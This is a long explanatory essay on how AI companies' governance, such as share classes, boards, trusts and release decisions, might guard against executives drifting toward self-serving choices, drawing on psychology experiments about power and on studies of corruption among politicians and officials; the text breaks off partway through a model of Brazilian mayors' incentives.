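# Designing AI developers' decision procedures to resist leaders' drift toward self-serving choices

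## What leaders of AI developers decide, and what self-serving drift means

AI developers are companies that train large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two of the best known. At each company, a few executives and directors decide what to build, when to release it and which precautions to take, and their choices affect many people who are not customers. Anthropic warns prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

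That kind of authority may change the people who hold it. Power here means the capacity to change other people's situation by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. A leader who took the job out of concern for safety may, over some years, come to prefer whatever protects their own fortune or position. AI developers have adopted arrangements that might check such a leader, including independent boards, a nonprofit parent, a trust and published safety rules. How much these protect against drift depends partly on leaders' psychology and partly on who can rewrite the arrangements.

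### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

A company belongs to its shareholders. A share normally carries a claim on the company's profits and value, and a vote. Shareholders elect the directors, who form the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the company and decides nearly everything else.

The company's ground rules are in its charter, a legal document that sets its purpose and its kinds of shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people it affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, gives that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's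 long-term good. OpenAI also uses the name "Charter" for a separate statement of principles that commits the company and its staff to developing AI safely.

Shareholders' voting power need not match their financial stake. A company with multi-class shares gives some shares more votes than others, or special voting rights. Anthropic has five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits and value | Votes |
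|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | No | 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
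| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The co-founders' single share gives them founder control, the ability to decide shareholder votes or board seats regardless of how much of the company they own. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but Lichtenberg pointed out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

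### The decisions at stake

A decision right is the recognised authority to make, block or reverse a given decision. At an AI developer, the most visible one is the right to release a model or hold it back. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from time on the market with the best model, while longer testing gives its safety researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt the release. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar Stokel-Walker interviewed, did not think he had seen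 any explicit mandate for deferring to the board.

Leaders also consider rivals when making these decisions. In an October 2022 email, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company soon release a language model that could run on consumer hardware, before its rival Stability or someone else did. One reason he gave was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison reproduced the email after it came out in court.

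Leaders may also waive a safety threshold. Many thresholds come from a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Leaders can waive a threshold without calling it a waiver, by judging that a model has not quite reached it or that a lighter safeguard will do. The temptation to do so is a case of moral hazard, in which the decision-maker keeps the gains from a risk while others bear much of the loss.

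Leaders also decide how to allocate computing power. In a 2017 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told his colleagues that what mattered was "the size and speed of our experiments". Chips that a company assigns to a product are not available for safety research, and vice versa. Jan Leike, a safety leader at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that the company had a lot more to do.

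Leaders also decide who gets access to a model and when. In April, Mother Jones (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI would give its next model only to a select group of companies. Such a restriction can keep a dangerous capability from careless users. It can also reward allies, and the announcement would look much the same in either case.

Finally, leaders influence the rules that determine how much control they have over the company, such as how many votes their shares carry, who elects the directors, and who may dismiss the chief executive. Changing these rules has wider effects than a bad decision about releasing one model, because it affects every later release and whether anyone can change the rules back.

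### Self-serving drift and four things that resemble it

Self-serving drift is a gradual shift in a leader's decisions toward the leader's own wealth, status or control, whether or not the leader notices it. A small example comes from September 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and its founders were negotiating with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, over a new for-profit company. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" to drive their decisions. They had expected valuable shares, and so had not objected to the amount of control Musk wanted. They also feared that Musk would keep absolute control as the company approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match human intelligence, "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had written a week earlier that his initial control would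 "change quickly". He broke off the talks nine minutes after the letter went out, so nobody can check who was right. Because they were negotiating, Sutskever and Brockman had reason to make Musk's ambitions look bad. Their admission about themselves deserves more weight because it did not serve their interests.

Mission drift is an organisation's move away from its stated purpose, whatever the cause. Self-serving leaders can cause it, but so can market pressure on leaders who have not changed. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024) that OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money after donations fell short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Elon Musk's car company, Tesla, had predicted drift from market pressure in January 2018. He told Musk that OpenAI could not fund itself on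 a scale to compete with Google, and that if it sought profit, products would distract it from research and investors might push it in the wrong direction.

One can distinguish competitive pressure from self-serving drift by comparing rival companies under different leaders, or by watching what happens when a company changes leaders and the competition stays the same. Decisions are most informative when the company's interest and the leader's diverge. Competition explains why a developer raises billions, but it explains less well why the chief executive should be hard to dismiss. Founders can reply that secure control lets them resist investors.

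An honest change of mind is harder to separate from self-serving drift, as the same turn toward profit shows. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's lawsuit over that turn, OpenAI argues that the founders, including Musk, concluded in 2017 that it was necessary because a nonprofit could not raise enough money. OpenAI quotes at length from Brockman's private journal from that November, which Musk's lawyers had quoted in fragments. Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, since if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". He worried about raising billions. He also wrote, of Musk, "the true answer is that we want him out". The journal therefore contains evidence of both a public-spirited reason and a struggle for control, and each side chose its extracts to win a case.

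Dated private records like these are still among the best evidence. An honest change of mind should leave written reasons from before the leader could see a personal gain, and the leader should have presented those reasons to the people most likely to object. A drifting leader may be sincere, so sincerity doesn't settle whether a leader has drifted. A better test is whether the leader accepts the same reasoning when its conclusion goes against their own interests, such as when it requires giving up a board seat.

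Some leaders may have been self-serving from the start, in which case they did not drift. In its coverage of a court filing by former OpenAI employees, Fortune (2025) reported an allegation that the company had used its charter and mission "all along as a facade". Showing drift requires comparing a person's conduct before and after they gained power. Comparing powerful people with everyone else is not enough, because ambitious people may be more likely to reach the top. Better vetting would help avoid selecting self-serving leaders, but even a well-chosen leader may drift.

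Finally, open fraud is knowing deception for gain. In 2023, a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, of defrauding customers. Fraud involves false statements and a person who knew they were false, and prosecutors can look for both. Self-serving drift can happen without anyone lying or breaking the law.

The jury in Musk's case against Altman and Brockman did not examine these explanations, because it found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. It therefore did not decide whether the defendants had betrayed OpenAI's mission (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If that question can stay open after three weeks of trial and many private papers, a board with less information will seldom be able to prove drift while it is happening. That favours safeguards that apply automatically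 to a type of decision over safeguards that depend on someone accusing the leader.

### The argument and what would count against it

The case for building such safeguards rests on four premises:

1. Power shifts people's choices toward their own interests.
2. This holds for people like the executives of AI developers.
3. Procedures can counter the shift.
4. The procedures survive a leader who wants them changed.

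Approach-inhibition theory, from psychology, offers a mechanism for the first premise. It holds that power makes people more attentive to rewards and less restrained. Experiments could undermine the premise if people given power at random treated others no worse than before, and so could records that follow people into office and show no change in their behavior. Stories of corrupt leaders are much weaker evidence, because leaders who stay decent rarely make the news.

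Two chief executives have offered some testimony for the second premise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and called the money to be made from AI a "trap", in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised. Altman wrote that April that AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" and "makes people do crazy things", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He was referring to the wish to be the one who controls AGI. These statements are not measurements, and a leader who can describe a temptation may or may not resist it. If AI executives repeatedly gave up money or control when nobody could force them to, that would be evidence against the premise. The Anthropic founders' pledge is some evidence of this for wealth, but not for control, which they keep.

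The argument would still hold with weaker versions of both premises. Sutskever and Brockman objected to any arrangement under which Musk "could become a dictator" if he wished, given that they could design another. They did not need to show that he would become one. When the possible harm is very large, even a modest chance of drift justifies a safeguard that works and has few drawbacks.

The third premise is that such a procedure works. Trials in which managers or officials under a procedure behaved no better than others would count against it, as would signs that they had only learned to write better justifications. Even if a procedure keeps a leader honest, the company still faces the same competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that caution at one developer does no good if its peers race ahead, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a refusal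 to slow frontier AI development on its own.

The fourth premise concerns the old problem of what James Madison called "parchment barriers" against "the encroaching spirit of power", words that Ball quotes at the start of *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the first post on an OpenAI blog. It would count against the premise if a leader could amend a procedure or choose the people who apply it, either alone or with allies who are easy to assemble. In Mowshowitz's reading, for example, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Cases in which a leader used such a power would be stronger evidence against the premise. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI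 safety, so the episode is better evidence about the board's strength than about drift in Altman. The best support for the premise would be a leader who tried to remove a constraint and failed. If no leader has yet challenged a constraint, it may be strong, or it may never have blocked anything a leader wanted to do.

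## What power does to people in psychological experiments

The first premise, that power shifts people's choices toward their own interests, is hard to test on real leaders, because selfish people may be better at getting the job. Psychologists avoid this problem by assigning power at random. If the people assigned to be bosses then take more for themselves than the others do, ambition cannot explain the difference. But the power in these experiments is small, brief and sometimes imaginary.

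### Approach-inhibition theory

Most of this research starts from approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). The definition of power given earlier comes from that paper, which separates power from three things that often accompany it: status (respect that others grant), authority (which comes from a formal role) and dominance (behavior aimed at gaining power). A person can have any of these without the others. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but his return within days suggests that they had less power than their role implied.

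The theory borrows from the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who described two systems that regulate motivation. The behavioral approach system responds to rewards and opportunities, and moves a person toward them. The behavioral inhibition system responds to threats and punishment, interrupts whatever the person is doing, and makes them watchful and anxious.

Keltner and colleagues reason that powerful people live among plentiful rewards and meet few others who can stop or punish them, so their approach system is more active. Four things should follow:

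- **Mood:** they feel more positive emotion.
- **Attention:** they notice rewards more readily.
- **Thinking:** they judge quickly, relying on rules of thumb and stereotypes.
- **Behavior:** they act on impulse and in line with their own inclinations, with less regard for how others will react.

People without power face more threats and constraints, so their inhibition system should be more active. This should make them feel worse, watch for danger, think more carefully and hold back.

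Some of the early evidence was that powerful people took second helpings more readily, ate more messily and interrupted more. To argue that power makes people think less carefully, Keltner and colleagues cited the US Supreme Court, where justices writing for a minority reasoned in more complex ways than those writing for a unanimous court. That example is weaker than it looks, because only the dissenters had an opposing argument to answer.

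The theory suggests how a leader could drift while remaining sincere. An executive may see the gains from a release more vividly than the hazards, feel good about those gains and decide quickly. Keltner and colleagues expected power to loosen restraint less in people who had to account for their decisions or whose position was insecure, and expected the effect to vary between individuals and cultures. Later experiments tested whether accountability reduces power's effect on restraint.

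### What hundreds of studies add up to

In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, a meta-analysis, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 results from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants in all. They tested the theory's predictions about mood, attention, thinking and behavior, and judged the theory well supported. Power was more strongly linked to pursuing rewards (approach) than to ignoring threats (reduced inhibition).

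Sabey and colleagues also found that power affects behavior mostly through feelings. Researchers had tended to assume that it works by changing how people think, Sabey said in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from his university's W. P. Carey School of Business. If feelings matter more, asking leaders to reflect harder before a decision addresses the smaller part of the problem. But combined correlations cannot establish that the feelings came first, since acting boldly may also lift a person's mood.

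Wei and Jiao's *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2024) combined 261 results from 154 Chinese and English studies. It found a correlation of 0.204 between power and approach behavior, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If half of all people act boldly in some situation, a correlation of that size would mean that about 60% of the powerful do so, compared with about 40% of the powerless.

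Wei and Jiao also sorted the behavior by whether it is usually welcome.

| Behavior | Examples | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, welcome | Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 0.213 |
| Approach, unwelcome | Dishonesty, aggression, self-serving conduct | 0.192 |
| Inhibition, welcome | Helping, altruism | −0.074 (may be zero) |
| Inhibition, unwelcome | Silence, withdrawal, compliance | −0.237 |

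Power was associated with self-serving conduct about as strongly as with speaking up. Quoting the overall result as proof that power corrupts therefore omits half of the finding. A company that wants bold leaders will have trouble getting them to speak up without also getting more self-serving conduct.

Another of their findings makes this research harder to apply to executives. Wei and Jiao separated people's positions from how powerful they felt. Feeling powerful accounted for 89% of what the two together explained about approach behavior, and position for 11%. After they controlled for that feeling, a higher position was associated with slightly more inhibition. A chief executive who worries daily about investors and rivals may have a great deal of power without feeling powerful. The feeling is also harder to interpret as a cause, because Wei and Jiao's measure of it combines experiments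 that induced a sense of power with surveys, in which people who report feeling powerful may simply have been confident to begin with.

### Leaders dividing real money

Most of what these researchers measure, such as mood or willingness to speak, harms nobody. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested selfishness directly in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They randomly picked 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university to be leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points that the researchers converted into cash. The followers sat in the same room and had no say.

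A leader with one follower began with 220 points against the follower's 190, and could leave things there or choose a change.

| Option | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No change | No change |
| Generous | −10 | +20 |
| Selfish | +50 | −60 |
| Very selfish | +150 | −180 |

Both selfish options reduce the total payoff, because followers lose six points for every five the leader gains. Bendahan and colleagues varied power in two ways. Some leaders had one follower, while others had three, who split the loss. Some leaders had only the first three options, while others could also choose the very selfish one. Each leader saw only one version and did not know there were others. Leaders in the strongest position were an estimated twice as likely to choose a selfish option as those in the weakest.

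| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A second experiment comes closer to testing drift, because it followed the same people as their power grew. Its 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should choose. Only 3% picked the selfish option, and everyone heard the result. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and in the third they also gained the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

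Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% and then 39%. Among the others it stayed between 13% and 15%. Many leaders also did what they had said a responsible leader would not do. Of those who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 81% of the leaders who gained power chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those who did not gain power. Since more than half of the leaders with little power did this too, a good deal of the selfishness had nothing to do with extra power.

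Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of what a leader gets out of a decision:

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is how far the leader goes in taking from others, and *l* is the gain from each further step. Leaders lose nothing by taking up to the social norm *n*. Each step beyond it causes discomfort *c*, so they continue only if *l* is larger than *c*. In this model, the leader's power *p* corrupts by reducing *c*.

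The experiments do not establish that the discomfort fell. When a leader with three followers gains 50 points, each follower loses 20 points instead of 60, and the leader may feel less guilty for that reason alone. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to officials who raid public funds at a small cost to each taxpayer. The fourth option raises a different problem because it triples the possible gain. A leader who needed 100 points to make up for the guilt of breaking the norm at all would turn down 50 points and accept 150, with no change of character. The second experiment gives some support to this reading. The extra followers alone raised consistent selfishness by only five percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger increase came with the more lucrative option.

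If leaders act selfishly because of the options available to them, removing those options works immediately, whoever has the job. If power weakens their scruples, they may find some other way to benefit. Giurge and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, found signs that power does weaken scruples in another paid experiment, which varied how many followers leaders had and which options they could choose. Power increased self-interest both in the setting where people held it and outside that setting, and more tempting options inside the setting do not easily explain the increase outside it. They also found what they call suggestive evidence that power over more people has this effect by weakening principled moral reasoning.

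Leaders of an AI developer face a moral hazard because they are tempted to make self-serving choices whose harm is spread thinly. A hasty release, for example, imposes a small risk on each of millions of strangers. A safeguard against such choices would be useful even if power had not changed the leaders' character.

### Whether the powerful hold others to stricter standards

Leaders may condemn others for things they excuse in themselves. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) compared people's moral judgments with their conduct in five small experiments. In the first, 61 Dutch students recalled a time when they had either high or low power. Half of them then judged how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in private and reported how many lottery tickets they had won, which gave them a chance to cheat. Students who had recalled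 high power judged overstating expenses more harshly in the first group and claimed more tickets in the second.

That evidence is fragile, because each group had about 15 people and the difference in judgment fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The conduct and the judgment also concerned different offenses, so in the next three experiments students judged the same act, such as speeding when late or keeping a stolen bicycle, done by themselves or by someone else. Students with high power were more lenient toward themselves. But in the last experiment, students who recalled power they felt they had not deserved were stricter with themselves than with others. If that result is right, a sense of entitlement causes part of the effect, and founders who believe they have earned their control need closer watching than those who feel lucky to have it.

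Separate research also supports the harsh half of this pattern. Wiltermuth and Flynn (2013), in *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace*, argue that power makes people see right and wrong as less ambiguous, which affects how severely they punish. An unusually certain leader may be harder to argue with about a borderline safety decision, whether or not the certainty serves the leader's interests.

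Other researchers found less to worry about. Science Trends' *Powerful People And Moral Decisions*, a summary by the researchers who ran the studies, reports that power strengthened two opposing kinds of moral thinking, one based on fixed rules and the other on consequences. The two roughly offset each other, and powerful people's decisions in moral dilemmas usually matched everyone else's. This is in tension with the finding of Giurge and colleagues that power weakens principled reasoning. It conflicts less with the money experiments, since a person can reason well about a hypothetical dilemma and still take the money.

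### Imagined power, failed replications and fabricated data

*How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) describes some of the forms that power takes in these experiments. In one, participants helped to choose interns and heard that their opinion would count for 30% of the final decision. In others, participants played managers whose evaluations determined what their subordinates earned. Many researchers simply asked people to write about a time when they had power.

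Bendahan and colleagues used real stakes partly because of objections that *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) had raised to such recall exercises. Remembering power is not the same as having it, and participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly, since writing about being in charge gives them a fairly strong hint. Guinote replies that the various methods generally produce similar effects, which would be surprising if participants in the recall exercises were only trying to please the experimenter. The reply is fair, but it depends on the published results, and journals have tended to favor studies that find an effect.

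*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated a 2009 experiment with 295 participants, compared with 113 in the original. The original study found that social power (influence over others) and personal power (freedom from others' influence) both increased people's tendency to approach rewards and opportunities, but had opposite effects on stereotyping. The replication did not find the effect on approach. People who recalled social power did stereotype less than people who recalled personal power, but neither group differed significantly from people who recalled neither, and the effects were much smaller than in the original.

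The original researchers disagreed in an invited reply, *Social and Personal Power*. They counted it as a success that the two kinds of power again produced similar levels of approach. This is the weakest part of their reply, because two exercises that had no effect would also produce similar levels. They attributed the missing effect on approach to a change in the instructions, and the weak results on stereotyping to an unreliable measure. Both explanations are possible, but if a change in wording can remove the effect, we are unlikely to learn much about running a company from it.

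Research on power poses had similar problems. Körner and Schütz, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, conclude that expansive postures affect how people feel but not their physiology, and that it is unclear whether they affect behavior. Feeling powerful may therefore correlate with bold behavior in surveys without being enough to cause it.

A more serious problem is that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who admitted in 2011 to fabricating data, co-wrote both the 2009 study and the hypocrisy paper. Journals have since retracted more than 50 of his papers. These two do not appear to be among them, and Lammers was lead author on both. Their data could still be unreliable, however, so the hypocrisy findings should carry little weight until independent teams replicate them.

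The case that power encourages self-serving choices does not depend on Stapel's work. Keltner and colleagues developed their theory without him, and Bendahan and colleagues ran their own experiments. Their second experiment was also a stronger test of hypocrisy, because leaders first said what a responsible leader should do and then had to give up money to do it.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

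A rival view is that power mostly frees people to act as they were already inclined to. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) examined moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, a sense of power was associated with more self-interest among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

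In Guinote's broader account, power strengthens the pursuit of whatever goal matters most to a person at the time, which is often a duty of the role rather than a personal pleasure. Guinote and Chen (2018), in *Power as Active Self*, describe power as magnifying the part of the self that is active at a given moment. A charitable person in a cutthroat office may therefore behave charitably or ruthlessly, depending on which tendency the situation brings out. If beating a rival is the goal on everyone's mind at an AI developer, power would make a leader pursue it harder, and an outsider could easily mistake the result for self-serving drift.

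Power can also make people more helpful. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power increased helping more than status did, in tests where helping did not raise the helper's status. Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business that powerful people are more likely to help others, but also to be aggressive and take risks. The average effect on helping may be close to zero, however. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power. In one of their analyses, covering 105 results, power lowered helping by 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.10. An average near zero could mean that power has no effect, or that it makes some people kinder and others meaner.

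The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is evidence against relying on selection to keep leaders from becoming selfish. Choosing leaders well would be the remedy if power only revealed character, and Sabey advises companies to select or train people with this in mind. Bendahan's team had measured the students' honesty weeks earlier with a personality questionnaire. Honest leaders behaved less selfishly at the start, but as their power grew, their selfishness rose about as much as other leaders' did. The researchers found no group that was unaffected, though power increased selfishness more than twice as steeply among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone.

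This does not refute DeCelles and colleagues, because honesty is not the same as moral identity and 168 leaders are too few to rule out a modest protective effect. It may matter more that DeCelles and colleagues looked at the psychological experience of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave people control over other people's money, which is closer to what an executive has. Until someone tests moral identity under those conditions, a company has reason to select leaders for integrity but not enough reason to rely on that alone.

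The way leaders are selected may also make matters worse. Guinote and Chen note that people who want to dominate are overrepresented at the top of hierarchies. If power magnifies existing traits and ambitious people are the ones who get it, experiments that randomly choose students to lead would make real leaders seem milder than they are. The rival view would then strengthen the case for safeguards.

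### From minutes in a laboratory to years in office

In the first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, the procedure took about 15 minutes, and the leaders were about 21 years old on average and earned between $12 and $21. They never had to face a follower who knew what they had done, and nobody could dismiss them. An AI executive is older, has far more at stake, and works in front of colleagues, directors and reporters.

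Some of these differences probably make the laboratory results too high. Bendahan and colleagues point out that most real leaders consider the chance of getting caught, which the leaders in their experiment had no reason to do. Anonymity also protected them from the loss of reputation that public figures have to worry about. Other differences probably make the results too low. The students knew exactly how much each option would cost their followers, and they had just heard their peers say which choice was responsible. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release doesn't know the payoffs this precisely. Because there is more room for honest disagreement, it is also easier to find good reasons for the profitable answer.

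The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of holding power for a long time. The second experiment followed people through 15 decisions, and each increase in selfishness coincided with a gain in power. Leaders whose power did not change showed no upward trend, so the experiment gives no sign that holding the same power for longer makes people worse. The results fit better with the idea that leaders' conduct changes when they gain new options, such as a larger block of votes or the right to overrule a safety team. Years in office could still have effects that no laboratory session can reproduce. Leaders may grow used to deference and surround themselves with people who agree with them, and they may also get bored with power and stop feeling powerful.

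These experiments support a modest version of the first premise. When ordinary people gain unchecked control over others' money, more of them take it, including some who had said they should not. This finding justifies caution about giving a leader a new and unreviewable power, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular chief executive is to drift, or how soon. Studies of long-serving chief executives, including work on whether they become overconfident, can follow people for years, but those executives were not given power at random, so it is harder to tell whether power changed them.

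## What has reduced self-serving choices among officials and managers

Researchers have used election results, asset declarations, wills and some governments' audits to study whether holding office enriches politicians and what restrains them. These records can cover whole careers, whereas laboratory sessions last minutes. The evidence on what restrains politicians bears directly on the premise that procedures can counter self-serving drift.

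### Whether office enriches its holders

British members of Parliament (MPs) tend to die richer than other people, but this may be because wealthy people are more likely to run and to win. To isolate the effect of holding office, *MPs for Sale?* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2009) compared the estates of winning and losing candidates. It covered 427 people who had run in reasonably competitive races between 1950 and 1970, of whom 165 won a seat and 262 never did.

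Winners and losers may still differ, so the comparison relies on the closest races. Someone who wins by 20 percentage points is probably a stronger candidate than someone who loses by 20. As the margin shrinks, luck decides more of the result, and the people on either side of zero should be much alike in money, schooling and ambition. One of them then gets the office and the other doesn't. If *Y* is a candidate's wealth at death and *Z* is the margin of victory (negative for losers), the effect of office is the jump in average wealth where *Z* crosses zero:

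effect = lim(*z*↓0) E[*Y* | *Z* = *z*] − lim(*z*↑0) E[*Y* | *Z* = *z*]

The first term is the average wealth of winners as their margin approaches zero, and the second is the same for losers. Near the threshold, who wins is roughly random. Eggers and Hainmueller checked dozens of other characteristics, such as age and occupation, and found about as many differences between narrow winners and narrow losers as chance would produce. However, the result applies only to politicians in close races, who may behave better than those in safe seats because voters can more easily remove them.

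Conservatives narrowly elected to Parliament left estates of about £546,000 in 2007 prices, 83% more than the roughly £298,000 left by Conservatives who narrowly lost. The margin of error on that gain is wide, from 8% to 212%. Labour MPs had no detectable gain.

Conservative MPs got paid work outside Parliament, which was legal. They did not get rich on their salaries, since most new MPs took a pay cut. Winning a seat more than tripled the average number of directorships Conservatives held at listed companies, though that estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. By a rough calculation, directors' fees could account for much of the extra wealth. Nigel Lawson, for example, joined the board of Barclays Bank four months after resigning as finance minister, while still an MP, for about four times his parliamentary pay.

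Eggers and Hainmueller think Labour MPs gained less because trade unions controlled their careers. The unions provided most of the party's money and sponsored more than 40% of its MPs. An MP who defied a sponsoring union could lose the sponsorship and often, later, the seat. But the data cannot rule out other explanations, such as that socialist beliefs kept Labour MPs out of boardrooms or that companies had less use for them. Even if the unions were responsible, they were protecting their own influence, and any benefit to the public was incidental.

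Indian politicians must declare their assets each time they run, so researchers can track their wealth while they are alive. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) found that winners' assets grew 3% to 5% a year faster than those of runners-up, including in close elections. The difference was larger in more corrupt states and among ministers. *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (Chaudhary and Yuan, 2021) also found faster growth among senior Indian civil servants on fixed salaries, whose assets had a 10% higher annual growth rate after a transfer to an important ministry. This is closer to a test of drift, because it compares the same people before and after they gained power.

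None of these studies observed an official changing a decision for money. A company may hire an MP hoping for influence and get none. But officials with more power gained more, which is hard to explain unless somebody thought their power was worth paying for.

### Audits that officials know are coming

The best experiment on reducing self-dealing took place in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government money. Auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) told a randomly chosen group of the villages that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

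Corrupt officials write their own accounts, so Olken needed an independent measure of theft. Engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken estimated each road's cost from these data, subtracted it from what the village claimed to have spent, and counted the difference as missing. Because some sand always blows away, the team also built four short test roads to learn how much material honest builders lose.

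About 28% of the money for roads was missing in villages without the promised audit, and about 19% in villages with it. Most other versions of the calculation gave a similar reduction of about eight percentage points, but one gave a reduction of less than five points, which could have been due to chance. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards, so expecting an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

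Almost a fifth of the money disappeared even when officials knew they would be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as missing receipts, which could not prove theft. Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken cautiously interprets this as a switch from one kind of corruption to another. A company that scrutinises only its leaders' pay, or only their decisions about releasing models, could see a similar switch.

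Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to monitor the projects by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average amount of missing money hardly changed. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that greater participation substantially reduced missing money where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when a credible authority is already doing it. If so, adding a second check to a company may achieve less than the check's designers expect.

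### Mayors who can and cannot run again

Brazilian mayors can serve two consecutive terms, so first-term mayors may face another election, while second-term mayors usually do not. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) compared the two groups using federal audits of 496 municipalities chosen by public lottery. First-term mayors stole a 27% smaller share of federal funds, a difference of about $55,000 in an average municipality.

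Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways, since they have already won twice. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared towns where the incumbent narrowly won with towns where the incumbent narrowly lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election and were presumably just as skilled. The result held in both comparisons.

A third explanation is that mayors learn to be corrupt as the years pass, which would be a form of self-serving drift. Ferraz and Finan cannot rule this out, but two findings suggest that it doesn't fully explain the difference. First-term mayors stole less even than second-term mayors with the same amount of political experience. The two groups also did not differ in violations that voters would hardly notice, such as attracting too few bidders for a contract or serving expired school lunches. If mayors got worse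 with time, these violations should have increased too. Second-term mayors seem to have stolen more mainly because they had less to lose, and elections seem to have restrained only the conduct voters could see.

Ferraz and Finan explain the restraint with a model in which corrupt mayors behave well in order to steal later. A first-term mayor can take a private gain *r* now and lose the next election, or forgo it and stay in office. The mayor forgoes it if

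*r* ≤ *δ*(*μ* + *E*)

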